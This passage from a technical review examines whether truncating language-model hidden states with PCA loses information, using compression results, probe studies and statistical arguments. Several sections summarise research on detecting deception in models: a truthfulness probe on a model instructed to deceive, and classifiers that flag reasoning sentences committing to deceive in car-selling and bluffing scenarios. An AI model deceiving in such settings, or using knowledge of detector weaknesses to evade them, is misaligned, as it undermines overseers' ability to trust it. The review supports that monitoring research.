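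The experiment has other weaknesses. Salfati fitted the components on 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on 16 held-out passages, far fewer than the 1,000 or more that the paper recommends for evaluating a model before deployment. Effects this large are unlikely to be sampling error, but the exact figures could change. Salfati did not compare the results with dropping random directions or test truncation on a larger model. Salfati also works at fraQtl AI, a compression company, and the GPT-2 result supports the approach Salfati argues for in a companion paper, which is to store every dimension at lower precision instead of dropping some.

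*Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes a similar gap in a larger model, though for input vectors rather than hidden states. It optimises a vector until Llama-3.1-8B, given that vector as input, reproduces a chosen text. About 83 components explain 99% of the variance along the optimisation path, but reproducing the text almost perfectly takes substantially more components.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disturbed hidden states about an eighth of the way through the layers of ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda separated the directions in which hidden states varied most between prompts, of which there were fewer than 30, from the thousands of low-variance directions. Scrambling the low-variance part of the hidden state while roughly preserving its length changed the next-token probabilities 50 to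 1,000 times as much as disturbing the high-variance directions.

Guda attributes this difference to the number of directions, and finds that each leading direction has a greater effect than a typical low-variance one. Halving the remainder had only about a sixtieth of the effect of scrambling it. Guda did not test truncation, which would remove the remainder entirely.

### Predictive directions in Mistral 7B

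Salfati also approached the question from the other end, by looking for directions that predict a later state and checking whether PCA would have kept them. The method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), takes two sets of vectors, x and y, recorded for the same tokens. It finds weight vectors a and b that make the correlation between a·x and b·y as large as possible. It then finds a second pair whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the first, and so on. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of

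Σₓₓ^(−1/2) Σₓᵧ Σᵧᵧ^(−1/2),

where Σₓₓ and Σᵧᵧ are the covariance matrices of the two sets and Σₓᵧ is the covariance between them. Multiplying one entry of x by 1,000 leaves the correlations unchanged, so CCA, unlike PCA, doesn't favour directions with large variance.

Salfati took x from the output of block 15 in Mistral 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and y from the output of block 31, the last. The 128 most predictive directions had a 4% overlap with the first 128 principal components. Salfati concludes that high-variance directions are "96% uncorrelated" with predictive ones.

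The paper doesn't define overlap. A common measure is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀV, divided by 128, where the columns of each matrix are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one of the subspaces. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and averages 128/4,096, or about 3%, for two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space. If Salfati used this measure, 4% is close to chance. PCA would then neither favour nor avoid the predictive directions, and "96% uncorrelated" would wrongly suggest that it avoids them. If Salfati instead averaged the absolute cosines between individual directions, chance would be about 1.2%, and 4% would be about three times that.

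Even a chance-level overlap would be weak evidence against PCA, because different directions can carry the same information. If one entry of a hidden state always equals a hundredth of another, their axes are perpendicular, but both entries carry the same signal. CCA also divides by the covariance, which can shift its weights towards low-variance directions. Salfati found that CCA directions predicted the last block with an R² 23% higher than that of the principal components. If that is a relative difference, the principal components' R² was about four fifths of the CCA directions' R².

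The sample was also small for this method. With 8,192 tokens and 4,096 dimensions on each side, CCA without a penalty would give a perfect correlation even between two sets of noise. Salfati used a ridge penalty, which reduces the problem by an unknown amount.

Block 31's output equals block 15's output plus whatever the 16 later blocks add, so a direction that those blocks neither read nor write would pass through unchanged and correlate perfectly. CCA therefore finds what persists between the two blocks, which isn't necessarily what the model uses.

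### Variance times sensitivity

Salfati explains the GPT-2 result with the formula

importance = variance × sensitivity.

Let z be a state's centred coordinate along one principal component. Discarding that component sets z to zero, which changes the loss by approximately −gz + ½cz², where g is the slope of the loss along the component and c is its curvature. If g and c are unrelated to z, the first term averages to zero and the second to ½cλ, where λ is the component's variance. The average change in loss therefore depends on both c and λ, but PCA ranks components by λ alone.

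Salfati measured sensitivity by adding noise along each component, with a standard deviation of 1% of the state's length, and recording the change in the next token's log-probability. Averaged over tokens, sensitivity was about the same in all 768 directions. If sensitivity is uniform, the formula makes importance proportional to variance, so PCA ranks the directions correctly and discarding the last 0.1% should be nearly harmless. Salfati draws the opposite conclusion, that importance is spread broadly and no direction is safe to discard.

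The formula's assumptions are probably the cause. Curvature may be related to z, which an average over tokens would hide. For example, a direction may hardly vary in most texts but matter greatly in the few where it does.

A language model's output is more sensitive to changes in some directions of the final hidden state than in others. A matrix called the unembedding converts this state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, sorted the state's directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, changes along the 5% of directions it amplified least moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

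This is because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by the same amount has no effect. If "cup" and "glass" are the two likely next words, a small change in the difference between their logits can reverse the prediction. The weakest directions account for a large share of these differences between leading candidates. Most of the extra loss came from a tenth of the texts.

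Xu's ranking depends only on the model's weights, so it isn't PCA. Removing the directions it ranked weakest raised the loss more than removing random ones. A truncation that also used how the hidden states vary did better than random removal in most models. So at this layer, variance is useful when combined with what the next matrix does.

### Compression methods that use PCA

Engineers have made models smaller by truncating their hidden states. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, start from a property of RMSNorm, the step that scales each hidden state to a fixed length before a block reads it. For any rotation Q,

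RMSNorm(XQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(X).

Rotating the residual stream onto its principal components doesn't change the model's output if the weight matrices include the reverse rotation. Slicing then deletes the rows and columns of those matrices that correspond to the components with the least variance. Each block has its own rotation, so an extra matrix in the residual connection converts between them.

Using PCA to remove 25% of the width raised perplexity from 5.47 to 7.24 for Llama 2 7B and from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama 2 70B. The 70B model kept 96% of its average accuracy on five sets of reasoning questions. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead removed the columns with the smallest norm, without PCA, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few columns.

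Slicing degrades newer Llama models more than Llama 2, but it degrades Qwen3-1.7B about as much as Llama 2. In *IrekoGPT*, Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Full width | 10% removed | 25% removed | 35% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.93 | 7.50 | 10.18 |
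| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 13.73 | 27.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 19.13 | 29.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 21.53 | 26.38 |

Removing 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions leaves about 2,660 but more than quadruples its perplexity. GPT-2's perplexity tripled when Salfati removed two thirds of its width. The two lines of work therefore don't conflict. Compression appears less damaging mainly because it removes far fewer dimensions. Researchers who reduce states of width 4,096 to between 64 and 512 components remove 87% to 98% of the dimensions.

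SliceGPT also has safeguards that Salfati's test lacked. It computes the components after RMSNorm has given every token the same length, so massive activations can't dominate. Ashkboos and colleagues used about two million tokens, and SliceGPT fits each block's components to the output of the blocks already sliced. When Moriello and colleagues instead fitted the components to the full-width model and truncated afterwards, as an interpretability researcher would, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 57 with 35% removed, compared with 27 when each block was fitted to the sliced output.

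Methods that use hidden states to compress the weight matrices face a similar trade-off. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) reports that its best method raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.11 to 7.38 at 20% compression and lowered its average accuracy from 65% to 56%. An older method, SVD-LLM, reached a perplexity of 14.95 at 40% compression.

Keys and values, the vectors that attention stores for each earlier token, compress much better. With *STAR-KV* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.3 on long-text retrieval at 60% compression, compared with 88.8 without it. But keys and values are projections of the hidden state used by attention in one layer, while every later layer uses the residual stream.

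### Classifiers with ten classes

The strongest case for harmless truncation comes from image recognition. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, truncated the input to the final layer of three networks that sort photographs into ten classes. Keeping 95% of the variance took 14 to 16 components and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in every network. The two ResNets have 512 dimensions at this layer. (The paper gives the same width for DenseNet121, but its own measurements imply a larger one.)

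Results for ResNet18 show where the limit lies.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 99% | −0.03 |
| 16 | 95% | −0.02 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 80% | −3.02 |
| 7 | 70% | −5.18 |

The break between nine and eight components occurs because at most nine directions of the hidden state can affect the answer. The final layer computes ten scores, and only the nine independent differences between them decide the class. Training also pushes the classes apart along these directions, which gives them large variance, so PCA finds them.

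Neither condition holds in the middle of a language model. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and about nine more blocks use the state after block 3, both for the prediction at its own position and for predictions at later positions. Yadav calls the dropped dimensions uninformative noise, which is fair for the ten-class decision, but the experiment doesn't test whether they hold other information about the photograph, such as its background.

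In an intermediate case, *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) truncates 512-dimensional T5 text representations before a decoder turns them back into tokens. With 128 components, which hold only 65% of the variance, the decoder still made most of the same choices. GPT-2 did far worse with 99% of the variance, so a share that is safe in one setting can't be assumed safe in another.

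The T5 experiment also shows that truncation can remove information about word order. When the words of a text were shuffled, the average full-width representation had a cosine of 0.78 to the original, compared with 0.97 when only 32 components were kept. The leading components mostly reflected which words were present, and much of the information about their order was in the remaining components.

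### Readable information that the model doesn't use

A researcher who keeps every dimension may still find information that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may still decode this information perfectly.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the model's final layer picked out the right answer for 74% of the questions that the model got wrong, on a task with about 50 possible answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe can read the count from the image patches that contain objects, but altering those patches has no effect on the answer. In middle layers, altering them changes the answer, although probes can barely read the count.

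*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the features most aligned with a truthfulness probe are also the ones that most affect the model's answer. The probe reads truthfulness from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, labels statements true or false. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split these states into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

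When they then removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists from the running model, 13% of its answers reversed. Removing 54 reversed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The gap between the first group and the probe-only group was narrower on held-out statements, at 12% and 8.5% respectively, so the model makes some use of features that mainly help the probe. The test also leaves out about a fifth of the signal, which the autoencoder doesn't capture.

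Explaining a model's answer requires directions that the model uses, but a detector can work with any reliable signal, including one the model doesn't use. So a truncation that ruins the model's predictions may still be good enough for a detector. The jailbreak detector of Azov and colleagues did best on text with 64 components from Gemma 3, though the GPT-2 results give no reason to think that Gemma 3 itself could run on so few.

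## Where readable signals lie among the principal components

Truncation harms a detector only if it drops the components that carry information about the property and the remaining ones can't make up for the loss. PCA orders components by variance, without using labels, so the informative ones may appear anywhere in the ranking.

### A two-axis example

In the constructed example from earlier, hidden states have two entries. The first has a variance of 100 and no relation to the label. The second centres on +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, here with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. A probe on both entries can put no weight on the first and split the second at zero. It then misclassifies only examples whose second entry is more than 3.3 standard deviations from their class mean, towards the other class, so its accuracy is 99.96%. PCA with *k* = 1 keeps the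 first entry, which holds 99% of the variance, and accuracy falls to 50%.

The calculation extends to any number of components. Let δⱼ be the distance between the two class means along component *j*, and νⱼ the variance within each class. The separation along that component is sⱼ = δⱼ/√νⱼ. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, the best linear probe has

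AUROC = Φ(√(s₁² + … + s_d²) / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Truncation keeps the first *k* terms of the sum. Their order depends on variance, but their size depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the variance within them. In the two-axis example, s₁ is 0 and s₂ is 6.7.

A signal can also lie in many components at once. Suppose 4,000 low-variance components each have a separation of 0.03. A probe on any one of them has an AUROC of 0.508, which is hard to tell from guessing, but the best probe on all of them has 0.91. Someone who checked the components one at a time would probably conclude that they contained nothing. (Learning 4,000 small weights takes many labelled examples, so a real probe would do worse than the best one.)

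### Signals that the leading components miss

How recently a model learned something is hard to see in the leading components. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one after another. They replaced each name with a random alias so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about the person. Then they asked the model what each alias meant, using wording that was not in the training data, and recorded its hidden states.

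At layer 13 of 16, a logistic probe on the last token distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases held out from the probe's training. Accuracy was 50% when Krasheninnikov and colleagues shuffled the labels or mixed the six sets from the start of training. The probe was therefore detecting the order of training.

In a PCA on a two-set version of the experiment, the first component explained less than 7% of the variance, the second less than 6%, and the first ten together less than 30%. Early and late aliases overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components. This isn't surprising, because the prompts differ only in the alias, and most of the variance probably reflects which alias a prompt contains.

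In the model trained in six stages, recency accounts for little of the variance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the states for each set and found the plane that best fits the six averages. This plane held 1.13% of the variance of the individual states. A random plane in the model's 2,048 dimensions would hold about 0.1% on average, so the states vary more in the fitted plane than in a typical one, but far less than along the leading components.

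Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction is orthogonal to the dominant modes of variation, but their plot supports this only for the first two components. They did not train a probe on truncated states, so 64 or 256 components might have been enough to recover the signal. Even in the first two components, a weak signal could be hard to see in a plot, because two classes that a probe separates with 90% accuracy overlap visibly even along the probe's own direction.

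Miao and colleagues trained probes to predict the error in the model's probability p for an answer option, which is 1 − p when the option is correct and −p when it is wrong. For each layer, they kept between 1 and 100 of the 4,096 principal components of the hidden states, fitted a ridge regression and measured R² on held-out data.

R² rose gradually with the number of components and was still rising at 100 in every group of layers. In layers 20 to 29, it reached 0.06 to 0.07. In layers 0 to 4, three components held over 90% of the variance, but adding more kept improving the prediction. This is good evidence against choosing *k* by explained variance.

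The sweep is weaker evidence for keeping full width because it stops at 2.4% of the components, and the curve might flatten at 150 components or keep rising to 4,096. The signal is also faint, since an R² of 0.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 between predicted and actual errors. Miao and colleagues later used full-width probes in a method that raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-7B-Chat from 56% to 73% on RACE, a reading comprehension test. But they did not run the same method with truncated states, so the result doesn't show how much of that gain needs full width.

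Another result in the same paper suggests that the leading components are not an especially good choice of directions. Miao and colleagues trained small neural networks on the 128-number outputs of single attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention). The best of the 960 heads in DeepSeek-7B-Chat reached an R² of 0.085, higher than the R² from 100 components of the whole residual stream, though the average head reached only 0.022. The comparison favors the best head, because the best of 960 will look good partly by luck and a neural network can find patterns that ridge regression can't.

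### Signals in the leading components

Refusals are much easier to find. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and had the model judge each of its own answers as correct, wrong or a refusal. Kazei recorded the 2,048 entries of the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model answered. By default, Kazei standardised the entries, kept 16 principal components and trained a logistic probe on them.

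At the last layer, this probe separated 147 refusals from 402 wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong". A probe on only the first two components was almost as accurate, reaching 86.9% at layer 18. On a plot of the first two components at the last layer, the refusals formed a visible cluster.

The model's wording may explain this. Qwen3-1.7B opens nearly every refusal with "As of my knowledge cutoff" or a similar phrase, and the unembedding turns the last layer's state directly into logits. Whether the next word is "As" therefore makes a large and consistent difference to the state, and PCA puts large differences first. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that the first component in LLaMA2-7B-Chat mostly affected the format of the answer.

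To check the choice of 16 components, Kazei repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 32, 48 and 64. For each property, the best accuracy varied by at most 5 percentage points. The properties included refusal, correctness and whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended.

The check did not test the full-width hidden states. Kazei reasonably expected a logistic regression on all 2,048 entries to overfit badly with so few examples. But the regression already included a penalty on large weights, and Kazei did not test whether a penalty would have been enough to prevent overfitting. The result shows that the choice between 4 and 64 components matters little, but it leaves open whether 64 components work as well as all 2,048 entries.

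Even the 5-point band offers limited reassurance. Each accuracy is the best across 29 layers, so a good result at one layer can hide a loss at another. Five points is also large compared with Kazei's main measure, the margin by which the probe beats classifiers that use only features of the question, such as its wording and subject. That margin was 7.4 points for refusals and 2.4 for correctness, so a 5-point shift could erase the correctness margin or triple it.

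Kazei's experiments also show that truncation can drop most of a useful direction without hurting a detector's performance. Using a published sparse autoencoder, Kazei found a feature that is active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. Adding its direction to the hidden state makes the model start its answer with "As" or a similar word. Scoring the hidden states along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.895.

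The 16 components contain little of that direction. The closest vector they can form has a cosine of 0.37 with it, and it took about 60 components to cover half of it. But the probe on 16 components had an AUROC of 0.944, and adding the missing direction did not improve it, because other directions already carried the same information. In a case like this, PCA does discard most of the direction, but the detector loses no measurable performance.

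The performance of Kazei's correctness probe hardly changes between 4 and 64 components, while the R² that Miao and colleagues report is still rising at 100. These results are compatible because the targets differ. Much of Kazei's correctness signal is already present in the question, since Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly and 20% of those about recent events. The kind of question probably accounts for much of the variance between prompts, so a few leading components can capture it.

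That kind of information doesn't help predict the target used by Miao and colleagues. For each question, the model's probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one option is correct, so the errors over all the options add up to zero. Knowing that a question is easy therefore gives no reason to predict a positive or negative error for any particular option. The probe has to tell the options apart, and the signal that distinguishes them may lie in many weak directions. The studies also differ in model, layer and measure of success, so this explanation needs a direct test. It suggests that the number of components needed to predict "correctness" depends on how much of it a researcher could have guessed from the prompt.

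### Why difference-of-means scores hide the loss

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate rhetorical questions from genuine requests for information, using 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. Most of their analysis uses 64 principal components. To justify this, they calculated difference-of-means scores with 64 components and at full width, in models including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The AUROC differed by less than one percentage point between the two at every layer.

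This result is clear for anyone who only wants difference-of-means scores on these data. But it is a weak test of whether the dropped components contain a signal, because those scores make little use of low-variance components.

The difference-of-means direction weights component *j* by δⱼ, the gap between the class means on that component, so the component adds δⱼ² to the gap between the classes' average scores. Since δⱼ = sⱼ√νⱼ, where νⱼ is the component's variance and sⱼ is the gap measured in standard deviations, this contribution equals sⱼ²νⱼ. The best linear probe uses the weight δⱼ/νⱼ, which makes the contribution sⱼ². If two components separate the classes equally well but one has a hundred times the variance, they contribute equally to the best probe's gap, while the high-variance component contributes a hundred times as much to the difference-of-means gap.

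The table works this out for two directions that both have a separation of 2, with variances within each class of 100 and 1. (The first principal component of such data lies within three degrees of the high-variance direction.)

| Probe | AUROC with both directions | AUROC with the high-variance direction only | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.2 |
| Best linear probe | 0.977 | 0.921 | 5.6 |

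Half of the squared separation lies in the dropped direction, and yet the difference-of-means test would report a loss of well under one point.

Sampling error can hide even more of the loss from truncation. In the two-axis example, truncation removes the entire signal. With 100 examples per class, the class averages on the first axis typically differ by about 1.4 through chance alone, while the true difference on the second axis is 2. The first axis has a standard deviation of 10, so it dominates the score, and the AUROC at full width is only about 0.58. Truncation lowers it to 0.5, a loss of 8 points. A logistic probe can learn to put almost no weight on the first axis, so it loses 50 points.

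Kazei's refusal data show that real probes differ in this way too. The difference of class means had 96% of its length in the plane of the first two principal components, compared with 47% for the logistic probe's direction. The angle between the two directions was 63 degrees. The logistic probe could use only 16 components, so a full-width probe might have relied on the leading ones even less.

Yao and colleagues' results show the same gap. On the Twitter questions, trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9, while difference of means reached about 0.8. The cosine between the two kinds of direction was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter and around 0.5 on Reddit. Trained probes therefore weight the 64 components quite differently from difference of means, and they might also have found something useful in the remaining components.

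Yao and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that 64 components would also be enough for trained probes, because the 64th holds well below 1% of the variance and each later one holds less still. They treated variance as a measure of relevance, which is the point in dispute. The later components could also hold a large share of the variance together, because there are thousands of them. If the 64th component held 0.2% of the variance, the later ones could together hold as much as 87%.

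The result from Yao and colleagues also applies only to components fitted to the same data. They ran PCA separately for Twitter and Reddit and compared each Twitter component with the Reddit component of the same rank. The average cosine was close to zero. Someone who fitted 64 components to Twitter posts and used them for Reddit comments would keep different directions from the ones they tested on Reddit.

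### Raw and truncated states in a deception detector

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) trained classifiers to compare raw states with truncated ones. They placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, such as selling a car with hidden defects or bluffing at cards. After many of the sentences in a model's reasoning, they generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They classed a sentence as a commitment to deceive if it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points, and as a commitment to honesty if it lowered the share by more than 30 points.

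The classifiers had to recognise these points from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the sentence. Merrill and Srivastava gave them either the raw state or 64, 128 or 256 principal components. The researchers usually trained the classifiers on four situations and tested them on the fifth. In a harder version, they trained them on one situation and tested them on each of the others.

With four training situations, raw states gave an AUROC between 0.645 and 0.714 for deception, which was higher than with PCA in three of the four models. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the signal lies in sparse or extreme directions that PCA weakens. Their other results are less consistent. The table shows the AUROC with raw states minus the AUROC with PCA, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean that raw states did better.

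| Model | Deception, four training situations | Honesty, four | Deception, one | Honesty, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.7 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | +2.2 | −0.2 | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | +1.9 | +3.9 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | −0.4 | +1.5 | −1.7 | +0.7 |

Raw states score higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, by about one point on average. Even the largest difference, 3.9 points, is only about 1.6 times its standard error, assuming the two scores' errors are independent. Both classifiers were tested on the same data, so a paired comparison might be more precise. These results suggest at most a small advantage for raw states.

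Merrill and Srivastava's choice of classifier further complicates the comparison. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and each branch of a tree compares one number with a threshold. Rotating the axes does not affect a linear probe with an ordinary penalty on its weights, but it changes what a tree can do in a single split. If one entry of the raw state is informative, a tree can split on it directly. After PCA, that entry is a mixture of many components, and the tree needs several splits to approximate it. So PCA could lower the score even if it kept every component. A run with all the components would have shown how much of the difference comes from rotation and how much from truncation.

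The paper reports that 128 components worked best but gives no separate scores for 64 and 256. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the extra components at 256 added noise or 128 came out ahead by chance. Other choices mattered more than the number of components. When Merrill and Srivastava combined PCA with measures of where the model attends, the AUROC for deception with four training situations rose by 2 to 8 points over PCA alone.

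### Plotting performance against *k*

None of these five studies plots a trained linear probe's performance as the number of components increases from a few to full width. Anyone who has saved the full hidden states can make this plot without running the language model again.

1. Split the examples into training and test sets. Keep related examples together, such as the options of one question or prompts written from one template. Fit PCA to the training set only.
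2. Take *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the largest number of components that the training set allows. Add the raw states, without PCA, as the last point.
3. At each *k*, train the kind of probe that the finished analysis will use. Choose the strength of the penalty separately each time, using validation data from within the training set.
4. Plot the test AUROC against *k*, and calculate how far each point differs from full width on the same test examples.

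The third step matters because a penalty that suits 16 components may be too weak for 4,096. If the researcher uses the same penalty for both, the full-width probe may score lower than it could. The fourth step matters because test sets are often small. The Reddit test set of Yao and colleagues has 484 examples, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Comparing two probes example by example usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them.

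The plot can also reveal mistakes in the code or settings. For a linear probe with a penalty on the squared length of its weights, the point for all available components should match the point for the raw states, as long as both use the same penalty and the components aren't rescaled. This holds even when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A new state will then lie partly outside the space that the training examples span, but the full-width probe has no weight there, because weight outside that space would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the two points differ, the code probably has a mistake or the settings don't match. With decision trees, the two points can differ even when the code and settings are correct, and the gap measures the effect of rotation.

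For the two-axis example, the curve rises from an AUROC of 0.5 at one component to almost exactly 1 at two. Real curves will rise less sharply. If the curve levels off by 64 components at the full-width AUROC, truncating to 64 is safe for that property at that layer, on similar data. If the full-width AUROC is clearly higher, the dropped components carry a signal that the kept ones can't replace. The full-width AUROC can also be lower, especially with few examples or noisy labels.

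Each layer needs its own curve because reporting only the best layer at each *k*, as Kazei did, can hide losses. The layer that works best with 16 components may not work best at full width.

Even if the curve is flat, the later components may contain signal that repeats what is in the leading ones, as with the refusal feature that Kazei's 16 components mostly missed. A researcher can check by running the sweep in reverse, removing the first *k* components and training on the rest. If a probe still works without the first 64, the signal is present in both parts. This matters for finding where a model represents refusal, but not for building a detector.

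## When few examples or noisy labels favour fewer dimensions

The strongest argument for reducing hidden states is that it can limit overfitting in the probe, and this argument doesn't depend on what the language model represents. A probe trained on 4,096 entries with only 500 labelled examples can fit chance patterns in the sample as easily as real ones. With fewer dimensions it can fit fewer chance patterns, which may justify losing some signal.

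### Why a wide probe can fit any labels

A linear probe fits every label exactly if some weights w and constant b satisfy Hw + b = y, where each row of H is one example's hidden state and y is the column of labels, each +1 or −1. With 500 examples and hidden states of width 4,096, this gives 500 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless some states are exact linear combinations of others, there are infinitely many solutions for every possible y, so the probe can fit random labels as well as the true ones.

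A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover shows how quickly this freedom disappears as dimensions are removed. For *n* points in *k* dimensions with no accidental alignments, the share of all possible labellings that a linear probe can reproduce equals the probability of getting at most *k* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 500 examples, the share is 1 when *k* is at least 499, exactly one half when *k* = 249, and less than one in 10⁶⁰ when *k* = 64.

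With real labels, overfitting shows up as a test score that is above chance but well below the training score. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derive this gap for linear regression on *k* components and *n* examples, when there are many dimensions and many examples. If the dropped components carry no signal, the squared error is the noise variance times (1 − *k*/*n*) on the training examples and the noise variance divided by (1 − *k*/*n*) on new ones. With 500 examples and 64 components, the errors are 0.87 and 1.15 times the noise variance. With 400 components they are 0.2 and 5 times the noise variance, so the error on new examples is 25 times the training error.

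### Truncation and ridge compared

Truncation, as noted earlier, multiplies the fitted weight on each component by 1 or 0. With s² standing for (n − 1) times the component's variance, ridge regression multiplies it by

s² / (s² + α).

With α = 1,000, the factor is 0.99 for a component with s² = 100,000, 0.5 for one with 1,000 and 0.01 for one with 10. (For logistic probes, the formula holds only approximately.)

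Which one predicts better depends on the true weights. Let β be the true weight on a component and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. Keeping the component unshrunk adds σ² to the probe's total squared error over the training inputs, measured against the noise-free targets. Dropping it adds s²β². Multiplying the fitted weight by a factor f adds

(1 − f)² s²β² + f²σ²,

which is smallest at f = s² / (s² + σ²/β²), where it is lower than the cost of either keeping or dropping. Ridge with α = σ²/β² uses exactly this factor. So if the true weights are equally large on all components, one penalty is ideal for every component, and no truncation can do as well. If the true weights are zero beyond the first few components, the ideal factor there is zero, which truncation achieves and ridge doesn't.

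A constructed example shows how much the choice of dimensions can affect the error. Suppose the states vary along 500 components, 20 with s² = 10,000 and 480 with s² = 1,000, and the noise variance is 1. In the first case, only the leading 20 components have nonzero true weights, of 0.1 each. In the second, all 500 have a true weight of about 0.032. The table gives the total squared error.

| Method | Signal in the first 20 only | Equal weights on all 500 |
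|---|---|---|
| Full width, no penalty | 500 | 500 |
| Truncation to 20 components | 20 | 500 |
| Full width, best ridge penalty | 122 | 258 |

Truncation is six times better than ridge in the first case, but ridge is about twice as good in the second. A shortage of examples therefore doesn't justify PCA unless the signal also lies in the leading components. Real hidden states meet this condition better for some properties, such as refusal, than for others.

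### Image features with wrong labels

The largest measured benefit of truncation comes from image recognition. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) used three networks with fixed weights, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recorded each network's features just before the final layer for 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then gave 0%, 20% or 40% of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label, trained logistic probes on the features, and tested the probes on 10,000 correctly labelled images.

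With 40% wrong labels, the accuracy of a probe on all 1,280 EfficientNet-B0 features fell from 88.8% to 49.0%, while a probe on about 60 principal components reached 85.0%. Reducing the dimensions raised accuracy by about 13 points for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which have 512 features each. For ResNet-18, it also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 21.7 points at full width to 4.1 with 40 components.

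Part of PCA's gain comes from having fewer dimensions. Random projections achieved 27 of the 36 points PCA gained for EfficientNet-B0, and about 7 of the 13 for the other two networks. PCA's choice of directions accounts for the rest. With correct labels, full width did as well as any smaller number of components, so keeping the extra directions did harm only when some labels were wrong.

These figures make PCA look better than it is, for two reasons. Wang and Zhang chose the best number of components after seeing the test results, and the full-width probe used the software's default penalty. In a fairer comparison, they trained on 4,000 images, some of them wrongly labelled, and chose the settings using 1,000 correctly labelled ones. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

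| Network | Wrong labels | Full width, default penalty | PCA, default penalty | PCA, tuned penalty | Full width, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 87.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

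The tuned full-width probe beat PCA with a tuned penalty in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. The 36-point gain therefore came mostly from the default penalty being poorly suited to noisy labels. Wang and Zhang draw the same conclusion and recommend using the sweep over components to diagnose overfitting and an ordinary tuned penalty to fix it.

The PCA probe may still have had a slight disadvantage. The options for the number of components included full width, so a search over every combination of components and penalty would have included the tuned full-width probe. Yet PCA lost every time, which suggests that Wang and Zhang fixed the number of components first, at the default penalty, and then tuned the penalty. A full search might have closed the gap but would be unlikely to reverse it.

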